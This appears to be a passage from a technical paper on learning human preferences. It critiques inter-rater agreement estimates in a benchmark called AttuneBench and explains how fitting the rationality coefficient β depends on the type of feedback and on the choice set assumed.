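The assumption that raters share one preference is the most doubtful, especially for emotional conversations. The first and third raters in *AttuneBench* agreed only 49.1% of the time, slightly less than chance, so the formula has no solution. Yet both agreed with the second rater more than 61% of the time. If all three had one preference and made independent errors, the first and third should have agreed at least 52.8% of the time, even if they differed in accuracy. Chance could explain a discrepancy this small, but the paper attributes the low agreement to real differences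 in preference.

Two people who want different things can disagree often even if neither makes mistakes, and each answer still carries a full bit of information about the preference of the person who gave it. The figure of 0.11 bits for emotional conversations is therefore a poor estimate of how much one rater's answers reveal about that rater's preferences.

Asking the same person twice avoids this problem but introduces others. People may remember their first answer, which inflates agreement, or change their minds, which lowers it. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval around 68.0% runs from about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to between 0.1 and nearly 0.5 bits.

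### No β for all three kinds of query

No published study appears to have fitted β separately to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections from the same people. The seven-person study by Ghosal and colleagues comes closest, but it left out corrections.

Recent methods use assumed values rather than measured ones. Larian and colleagues use the same coefficient β in their formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, has separate coefficients for demonstrations and comparisons, but uses these coefficients to simulate answers and does not estimate them from people.

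Even a study with many participants would have to choose a choice set before comparing the three values. Suppose a user in the room, whose reward is known, averages 2 out of a possible 3 points over many demonstrations. The fitted β is 0.8 if the researcher counts only the eight committed routes as options. For the same behaviour, it rises to 1.6 if the 56 neutral routes are also counted, because the user has to choose more reliably to avoid so many mediocre options.

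This problem is worse for corrections. If a person's every correction improved the trajectory a little but stopped far short of what they wanted, their fitted β would be infinite under the narrow reading. It would be much lower under the wide reading, which counts those corrections as mistakes because the person passed up better ones.
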